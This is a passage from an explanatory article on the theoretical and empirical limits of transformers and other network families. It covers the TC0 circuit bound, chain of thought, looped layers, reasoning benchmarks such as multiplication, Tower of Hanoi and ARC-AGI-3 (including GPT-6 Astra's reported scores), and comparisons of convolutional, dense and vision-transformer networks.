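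The cups work as a memory with 120 states, one for each possible order. NC1 consists of exactly the problems that polynomial-size circuits of some constant width can solve, a corollary of Barrington's theorem described in *Topology inside NC1* (2026).

### The unproved separation

If TC0 contained the cup problem, it would contain everything else in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. Complexity theorists generally believe that they differ, because nobody has found a way to compress all those rounds of combination into a fixed depth, but they have no proof. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can track five cups through a list of any length therefore depends on the two classes being different.

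*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (June 2026) calls proving super-polynomial lower bounds against TC0 "a central open problem". The known bounds are very weak. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit for parity needs at least about n^(1+ε) wires, where ε shrinks by a factor of about 2.41 with each extra layer. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that similar bounds for the cup problem would separate TC0 from NC1 if that factor could be made arbitrarily close to 1.

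AI systems proved many major results in complexity theory in 2026, but as of early December there appears to be no published proof that TC0 and NC1 differ. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 groups of OpenAI results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, none with a heading about TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

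Another OpenAI paper from November established the exact exponent for matrix multiplication. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows that this result also implies that any Boolean circuit that checks a list for repeated entries must grow slightly faster than linearly with its input. This bound can't separate TC0 from NC1, because checking for repeats is itself in TC0, where a circuit of fixed depth can compare every pair of entries at once.

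Experts disagree about how soon such questions will be settled. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), does not expect to live to see a proof of P ≠ NP by a person or a machine, because there is no good approach. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), thinks a proof is not far off. The matrix multiplication paper proved a lower bound that he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself settle the cup problem.

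### How long the list has to be

Even if the conjecture is true, the limit may only matter for inputs far longer than those used in practice, since twenty layers are enough for a million swaps.

To see why, suppose each position in the list starts with its own swap, written as a 5 by 5 table of zeros and ones. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if the cup now in spot i came from spot j. In the first layer, each position uses attention to fetch the table from one place back and combines it with its own. The distance doubles with each layer, to two places back, then four, then eight. After 20 layers, the last position has combined 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, swaps.

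The dense part of each layer does the combining. If b is the earlier table and a is the later one, then the combined table is:

c(i, k) = Σ r( a(i, j) + b(j, k) − 1 ), summed over j = 1 to 5

Here r replaces negative numbers with zero, so each term is 1 only if both entries are 1. The indices i, j and k each take five values, so there are 125 hidden units, compared with 2,048 in the dense part of the original base transformer. The construction also needs position vectors that let a head pick out a place at an exact distance.

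A network with dozens of layers can track the cups through a few hundred swaps if it has suitable weights. If a trained model of that depth loses track, the reason has to be that training did not find such weights, not the limit in the TC0 theorem.

### The same limit for dense and convolutional networks

A dense network of threshold units is a threshold circuit. If its depth is fixed and its size grows polynomially, it is in TC0 almost by definition. Most modern dense networks use ReLU instead of a threshold, but they still only add, multiply and compare numbers, which threshold circuits can do at a fixed depth if the precision is limited.

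The reverse is also true. Suppose a threshold gate should output 1 when a whole number s is at least k. Two ordinary units can replace it:

r(s − k + 1) − r(s − k)

This equals 1 if s is at least k and 0 otherwise. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* uses the fact that such replacements add little to a network's size to show how hard the question is for dense networks. If someone proved that a particular yes-or-no function of binary inputs needs more and more layers as the input grows, in any network with polynomially many units, they would also prove that the function is outside TC0. Telgarsky's theorem about depth avoids this obstacle because it concerns a function of a continuous variable.

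Convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers have the same limit, for the same reason. But many convolutional networks halve the length of the input at each stage. If designers add stages as the input grows, such a network can handle any length by combining the swaps in pairs, using the same filters at every stage.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. They call this the parallelism tradeoff. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved that Mamba and similar recurrent layers also have a TC0 limit. An older kind of recurrent network can keep the order of the cups in memory and update it after each swap. But it has to process the swaps one after another, which makes it slow to train on long sequences.

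### Writing down the steps

A language model can avoid the limit by writing intermediate text, known as a chain of thought. In the cup example, it can write the new order after every swap. Each step then requires only the last written order and the next swap, which a few layers can handle. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 1,000 written steps, so the computation is 1,000 times as deep as a single pass.

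In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's computational power depends on the number of intermediate tokens it writes before answering. The positive results in the table assume slightly idealised attention and normalisation.

| Steps written for n input tokens | Steps when n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
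|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | About 10 | At most problems solvable with memory proportional to log n |
| About n | About 1,000 | The five cups and every other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The transformer can solve all of them because it can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step the transformer writes down which symbol the machine wrote and which way it moved. Attention retrieves the symbol at the machine's current position by finding the last time the machine wrote there. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run the transformer for a polynomial number of steps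 in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve problems outside P in that many steps.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Zhiyuan Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for transformers with even less numerical precision. If every number has a fixed number of bits, a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can't compute parity. With T written steps, it can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing the value of one gate at a time. When they trained small transformers on several tasks, including combining rearrangements of five objects, written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

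With enough written steps, the architecture can in theory compute anything a conventional program can compute in polynomial time. But a problem that takes a million steps needs a million pieces of text, and the model has to get the steps right. Results on long tasks of this kind have been mixed.

### Using the same layers again

Another way to add depth is to pass the internal vectors through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. Raschka traces these looped transformers to a 2018 paper, *Universal Transformers*, and describes several recent ones. Nanbeige4.2-3B, released in July 2026, passes its vectors through 22 layers twice, making its computation as deep as an ordinary 44-layer model's. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B uses 48 layers four times, for a depth of 192.

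Models that loop their layers two or four times remain within the TC0 limit, because the number of passes is still fixed. In some designs the network determines how many passes each token gets, up to a set maximum. Looping changes what a network can compute on inputs of unlimited length only if the number of passes grows with the length of the input.

The depth doesn't have to grow quickly. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n can solve the cup problem and every other tracking task with a fixed number of states. It can also decide whether a path connects two points in a network of links, using a method similar to the doubling method described earlier for connected drawings. Under the usual conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth can solve neither the cup problem nor the path problem at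 every length.

The proof shows that a network of fixed depth could solve these problems only if its width grew faster than any polynomial in the input length n. A fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps would need more than about log n steps. Looping needs only about ten more rounds of combination when the input is 1,000 times as long.

A transformer with depth proportional to log n is not known to be able to solve every problem in P. It belongs to TC1, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows at that rate, and many theorists think some problems in P need much longer chains of dependent steps.

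*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Jonas Geiping and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment with a variable number of passes. Its recurrent-depth model has 3.5 billion weights and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Two layers process the input, four shared layers run repeatedly, and two more produce the output. At the start of every pass, the shared layers also receive the output of the first two layers, so the original input stays available. The number of passes varied randomly during training so that users could later choose how much computation to use.

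The computation is 36 layers deep with 8 passes, 132 layers deep with 32 passes, and 260 layers deep with 64 passes. Raschka reports that scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, mostly levelled off after about eight passes, while scores on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and short programming tasks (HumanEval) continued to improve.

This pattern fits the idea that tasks with more dependent steps need more depth. So does another 2025 study that Raschka describes, *Beyond Parameters*, which found that reusing layers improved a model's results on multi-step mathematics problems but barely changed how much information it could memorise. Neither finding tests the theorem, which is about how the required depth grows as inputs get longer.

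### Whether training finds the solution

The constructions above show only that suitable weights exist. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* also reports experiments that trained transformers on tracking tasks. The depth the transformers needed to learn these tasks closely matched the logarithmic growth predicted by the theory, so in this case, at least, the representational limit was a good guide to what training achieved.

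In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), Bingbin Liu and colleagues trained transformers to simulate many machines that have a fixed number of states and read a list of inputs. With ordinary training, the transformers often learned to do this with far fewer layers than the list had inputs. But the learned solutions could fail when the test lists differed from the training lists in length or in how often each input occurred.

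Merrill and Sabharwal propose using training to explore the open question. If a transformer trained on a problem thought to be outside TC0 generalised perfectly to harder examples, that would be a hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. Failure would be much weaker evidence that the problem is outside TC0, because transformers have trouble learning parity, which is certainly in TC0.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

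In September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, stated as fact that OpenAI had used looping in part of the model, and wrote that several OpenAI researchers had said the company limited how far it used the method.

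OpenAI has not confirmed the design. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but notes that the statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Readers also can't work out Astra's actual depth from the statement, because OpenAI never published the number of layers in GPT-4.

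If Pachocki's statement describes a fixed maximum, the TC0 limit applies to each token that Astra produces, with or without looping. Doubling the depth could still matter a great deal at practical lengths. In the construction for the cups, going from 20 layers to 40 raises the number of swaps the network can handle from about a million to about a trillion.

Astra also writes a chain of thought before it answers, which can add far more depth than the reported change in architecture. If each token depends on the one before, 10,000 tokens of reasoning make the computation up to 10,000 times as deep as a single pass.

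## Reasoning tests that transformers failed, and what happened next

A chain of thought adds useful depth only if the model gets the steps right. From 2023 onwards, researchers reported that language models failed at multiplying large numbers, slightly altered school word problems, long puzzles and puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Some took these failures as signs of a limit built into transformers. Most of the failures later shrank or disappeared, for reasons that differed between tests.

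### Multiplication

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They then fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on step-by-step solutions, and in two very long training runs that together cost $90,000.

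Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen rather than applying the rules of multiplication. When it answered correctly, the pieces it needed had usually appeared more often in the training data. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size not in the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake.

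They also made a theoretical argument about how errors build up. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and any mistake spoils the answer, it completes 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ = e^(100 × ln 0.99) ≈ e^(−1.005) ≈ 0.37

For 500 steps, the probability is below 1%. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one.

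The argument can allow for recovery. Let s(n) be the probability of having the correct result after n steps, ε the probability of a new mistake, and c the probability that a wrong result becomes right again at the next step. Then

s(n) = (1 − ε) s(n − 1) + c (1 − s(n − 1))

and s(n) settles at c / (c + ε). If c is zero, success eventually falls to zero. If ε is 0.01 and c is 0.09, success levels off at 90%, however long the task is. Dziri and colleagues expect c to be tiny because they consider only lucky recoveries, but a model that checks its work could have a much higher c. Nothing in the argument depends on attention, so it applies to any solver that makes occasional mistakes, including a person.

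Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for a more specific cause. They trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and give the answer without any working. With ordinary training, it got fewer than 1% right. They then trained the same kind of network on examples that included the full working, and removed a little more of it at each stage until only the question and answer were left. This network got 100% right.

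The middle digits cause the trouble. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0, and call them a(i) and b(j). The total for position k is

t(k) = Σ a(i) b(j) + carry from position k − 1, summed over all pairs with i + j = k

The last digit of t(k) goes into the answer and the rest carries over. In 1,234 × 5,678, the products for the thousands digit add up to 4 × 5 + 3 × 6 + 2 × 7 + 1 × 8 = 60. Adding the incoming carry of 6 makes 66, so the digit is 6 and the next carry is 6. The incoming carry depends on all the products further to the right.

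Under ordinary training, the network learned the three digits at the right-hand end and the one at the far left, but never the four in between. A 12-layer network got stuck in the same way. Size may still help, since Bai and colleagues cite a model with two billion weights that reached 95%. In the successful two-layer network, heads in the first layer picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, where the second layer could retrieve it. A third network learned to multiply without being shown any working, when the researchers also trained it to predict t(k).

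Changing the training method made the difference here, so the limit was in learning, not in what the network could represent. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, every step involves only neighbouring entries, and a network with 321 weights is enough to multiply them. Bai and colleagues point out that some commercial models may be using a calculator, so their correct answers are weaker evidence.

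### Altered word problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. A model may score well on it partly because the test problems were in its training data. To check this, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, showing each one eight worked examples and having it write out its steps.

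Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals. The score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, fell very little.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much scores varied from one set of 100 problems to another. For Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. But chance alone could explain a gap of that size. If a model had an 85% chance of solving each problem, whatever the names and numbers in it, the best and worst of 50 such sets would typically differ by about 16 points.

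Adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer lowered the models' accuracy by up to 65%. A problem about counting apples, for instance, might mention that some of them are small. Showing the models several solved versions of the same question did little to help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that current language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

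The experiment varied the wording of the problems but not the architecture, so it can't show that the transformer architecture caused the failure. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems in which all the information mattered. If so, training on problems with irrelevant details might fix the failure. Later models do far harder mathematics. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. That score makes trouble with school arithmetic unlikely, but the benchmark doesn't directly test whether the model ignores irrelevant clauses.

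### Puzzles of increasing size

By 2025, developers were selling reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several of these models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together.

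The models made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, models without a long chain of thought matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. Near the size where their accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

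*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that some answers were too long for the models to write out and that some puzzles had no solution. Both objections were partly right. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could output. A boat that holds three people can't get six or more pairs across. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues left out towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs.

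The collapse remained, beginning at seven or eight disks, even though eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens. The first mistake typically came around move 40. Random variation in the models' output wasn't the main cause either. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with randomness switched on, and failed at eight disks with it off.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, offered another explanation. They pointed out that the models started correctly and then slipped, so the problem lay in carrying out a plan, not in finding one. If each step is right with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

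H = ln s / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 70 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy that rises to about 700 steps, and at 99.99% to about 7,000. A small improvement on single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

The researchers tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number attached, and has to keep a running total as they name words from the list. Larger models lasted longer, but without a chain of thought, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell from almost perfect accuracy on the first turn to below 50% within 15 turns.

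The models also became less accurate as the task went on, contrary to the simple formula. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models had this problem too, but reasoning models did not. In tests of how many steps a model could do in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on the same network, managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. For this kind of task, training models to write out their reasoning helped most, and size also helped.

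This explains the Tower of Hanoi better than River Crossing, where the models often failed with just three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes 11 moves, so a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete it about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of River Crossing. If so, the models had not learned a general way to plan under its rules, and better execution alone would not help.

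In November 2025, software built around language models got much further with the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, a system would need to average fewer than one mistake in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of doing this. *LEAD* (2026) describes a simpler approach, in which the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the resulting position. Old mistakes in the conversation can't mislead the model, but if it returns a wrong position, the next move starts from there. A language model can therefore be part of a very reliable system, but much of the reliability comes from the software around it.

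### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

Language models made little progress on these puzzles for four years. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. The higher score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for paying a person to solve one.

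Chollet thought o3 could combine the small programs it had stored in training into new ones, as well as retrieve them. He guessed that it did this by searching through many possible chains of thought. He concluded that "architecture is everything", because more computation would not have got GPT-4 as far as o3. But the search he describes still has a language model at its core, so it changes how the model was trained and used, not which family of network it belongs to.

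Two details make the o3 result harder to interpret. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The benchmark had also become easier for other methods, and a combination of inexpensive programs from a public competition reached 81% on a private set of puzzles.

The third version replaced the grids with 135 simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels build on earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it isn't just the share of games completed.

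In spring 2026, two leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often identified what a button did but didn't work out why it mattered. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted what clicking did but still finished the first level in 37 actions. It then got stuck on the second level because it kept the same interpretation.

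Part of the problem was the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs and memory during a test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

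GPT-6 Astra improved on this in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories.

| Version | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, 2024 | Standard test | 5% |
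| 1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| 1 | o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| 3 | GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Standard harness | 0.43% |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard harness | 7.8% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Harness that preserves reasoning | 99.9% |

Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% exaggerates the difference between the models, because the harnesses were different. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. That improvement came from changes to the model, but OpenAI has not published enough to show whether size, training or architecture mattered most. The harness accounts for most of the remaining gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. Even with no extra reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% when the harness preserved its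 state and 35.2% when it did not.

For the human comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the harness that preserves reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure. Unlike Astra, the human players had no scratch pad.

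ARC Prize still does not call Astra an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they are much simpler than the real world. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached AGI but leaves it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

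### New mathematical proofs

Open problems in mathematics test reasoning differently because they have no known solution to memorise. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, by July 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

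These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat solutions they have seen. They also required long arguments in which one false step could have ruined the result. However, a failed attempt wastes only time and computation, and a system that can detect its mistakes and try again doesn't need 99.99% accuracy on the first attempt. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, comes with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. The proofs therefore show what such systems can do at their best, but not how reliably they complete a long routine task on the first attempt.

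### The Deterministic Horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that this kind of reliability has an architectural ceiling. In their main test, a model has to turn one order of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. A conventional program does this in under a tenth of a second. The researchers tested 12 models and measured each puzzle's difficulty by the fewest swaps needed to solve it. They call the difficulty at which a model's accuracy falls to 50% its horizon, and found horizons of 19 to 31 swaps.

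On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models scored 17 to 42% when they wrote out their own steps and 76 to 94% when they could call a solver. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Own steps | Own steps, told the smallest number of swaps | With solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.4% | 22.1% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 29.8% | 85.2% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 34.2% | 89.7% | 22 |
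| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 41.3% | 93.6% | 27 |
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 48.3% | 94.2% | 31 |

Guo and colleagues think that attention spreads out over more and more text as the chain of thought grows, so the model has increasing trouble retrieving the current order. Their formula for GPT-4o starts with an error rate of 2% per step and adds 0.1 percentage points with every step. The probability of making no mistake in d steps is then at most about

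exp( −0.02 d − 0.0005 d² )

This gives 50% accuracy at 22 steps and 35% at 30, where GPT-4o scored 34%. But they chose the formula's two numbers to fit GPT-4o's results, so the close match doesn't confirm the explanation. They also measured attention in five models and found that it became more spread out as accuracy fell. Both change as the task gets longer, so one need not cause the other. They estimate that the measured spreading accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors that the formula requires.

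Guo and colleagues' theoretical bound does not impose the ceiling either. With rough figures for GPT-4o, it allows a single attention layer to distinguish states containing about 18,425 bits of information, while the order of 16 items takes only 44 bits. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that total capacity is not the limiting factor, and that they have not proved a link between the bound and the growing errors. The TC0 limit can't explain those errors, because it applies to a single pass and these models write out their steps over many passes.

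The comparison with tools is weak evidence about architecture, because the solver does all the searching and tracking while the model only has to pass on the puzzle and copy the answer. A large gain shows that a solver is useful for such tasks, and it would probably help a person too.

Training is the more relevant test. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 optimal solutions, and its accuracy on the longer puzzles rose by only 0.9 percentage points. They take this as support for a ceiling, but they tried one small model, one modest dataset and one training method. A different method might do better, as one did for multiplication in Bai and colleagues' experiments.

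The horizon also differs between models. It rose from 20 swaps in the smaller Llama model to 28 in the larger one, and from 19 to 28 between two Qwen models. Guo and colleagues relate this to the width of the networks, but acknowledge that the total number of weights explains the four results at least as well. o3-mini has the longest horizon, although they describe it as smaller than o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. They suspect that its way of reasoning is responsible. They ran the reasoning models at medium effort or on default settings, so these models might do better at higher effort.

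Guo and colleagues found similar horizons on other tasks, including simulating a simple machine with a few states, so the result is not specific to swapping neighbours. But GPT-5, which was not among their 12 models, kept a running total for more than 2,100 steps in the test by Sinha and colleagues. That task also requires maintaining one exact state. It is simpler in some ways, but GPT-5's result is hard to reconcile with a general ceiling of about 30 steps for transformers.

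*The Deterministic Horizon* shows that 12 widely used models were unreliable at long, exact tasks, and that simple prompts barely helped. To show that attention causes the limit, researchers would have to train a transformer and another kind of network on the same examples and find that only the transformer reaches it. Guo and colleagues tested no other kind of network and leave that comparison to future work.

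## The families compared on the same tasks

Researchers have compared these network families on images, text and small grid puzzles. In a compute-matched comparison, every network gets the same amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Other comparisons match the number of weights or the amount of data instead. The choice of what to match can determine which network performs best.

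For example, the 3 by 3 convolution in the earlier table has 1,728 weights, but it applies them at all 1,024 positions of a 32 by 32 image, which takes about 1.8 million multiplications. A dense layer with the same number of weights does only 1,728 multiplications. A convolutional network therefore does far more computation than a dense network with equally many weights, and a dense network can have far more weights for the same amount of computation.

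### Images without convolution

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) tested whether a dense network could do well on it with a lot of help. They trained 16 CNNs, which together reached 93.8% accuracy. They then trained smaller networks to reproduce the scores that these CNNs gave to all ten classes, which contain more information about each picture than the correct label alone. They used an automatic search to choose the width and learning rate of each network.

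With 31.6 million weights, the best dense network scored 74.3%. A network of the same size with one convolutional layer scored 87.7%, and one with four scored 92.6%. A network with one convolutional layer reached 84.5% with only 1 million weights. Dense networks got worse with more than three layers. Urban and colleagues thought a shallow network without convolution was very unlikely ever to catch up if it had 100 million weights or fewer.

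Seven years later, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, got a dense network to 94.2% on the same test. It had 12 blocks of layers and 124 million weights, so it was outside the range of that prediction. Averaging the network's answers over 100 crops of each test picture raised the score to 95.5%. They had pretrained it on about 12 million labelled photographs, varied with random flips, crops and blends. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached only 75.4%, close to the 2016 result.

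A small CNN, ResNet-18, scored 93.2% when trained on CIFAR-10's own pictures. The dense network needed roughly 240 times as many pictures to do about as well, which shows a need for more data rather than a ceiling on accuracy. On ImageNet the dense network scored 51.5%, well behind ResNet-18's 69.7%, although it worked from smaller versions of the photographs. Averaging over crops had added about 8 points to that score, which suggests that the network had trouble with off-centre objects.

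Bachmann and colleagues also estimated that the best way to use 100 times as much computation is to make a dense network about 5 times larger and train it on about 20 times as many pictures. For transformers, the usual estimate is about 10 times for each. A dense network needs more examples because it has to learn from them what a convolution has built in.

MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021), which Tong and Pehlevan later tested, is a compromise. It cuts each picture into patches, and each layer reuses one small dense network for every patch and another for every feature.

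An experiment that shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way showed the effect of this weight sharing. A plain dense network would not be affected, because it has no information about which pixels are neighbours. Rearranging whole patches and the pixels inside them did not affect the Mixer either, but scattering the pixels over the whole picture reduced its accuracy by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a ResNet. The Mixer's success is therefore not evidence about dense networks without weight sharing.

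The Mixer also depends more on data than a vision transformer does. When both were trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the base-sized Mixer scored 76.4% and the transformer 79.7%. After pretraining on 300 million pictures, the largest Mixer scored 86.3% and the largest transformer 86.7%.

### Convolution with large budgets

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets at equal computation in 2020. When pretrained on 300 million images, the transformers reached the same accuracy with roughly a quarter to half of the computation. But when both were pretrained on only 9 million of those images, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar computation. It did better than the ResNet with 90 million or more. Networks that combined convolution with attention were slightly ahead at small computing budgets, but this lead disappeared in larger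 models.

This suggested that transformers would win at vision once there was enough data, but the ResNets were an older design. A newer CNN, NFNet-F4+, beat the largest vision transformer with less compute. Both are in the first four rows of the table below, which come from the comparison by Tolstikhin and colleagues.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then pretrained the NFNet family on about 4 billion labelled pictures without changing its design. They used about as much compute as the best transformers had. The last four rows show their results. A TPU is a Google chip for training neural networks, and a v4 core is in theory about twice as fast as a v3 core.

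| Network | Family | Pretraining pictures | Pretraining cost | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R152x4 | CNN (ResNet) | 300 million | 9,900 TPU-v3 core-days | 87.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 300 million | 2,300 TPU-v3 core-days | 88.6% |
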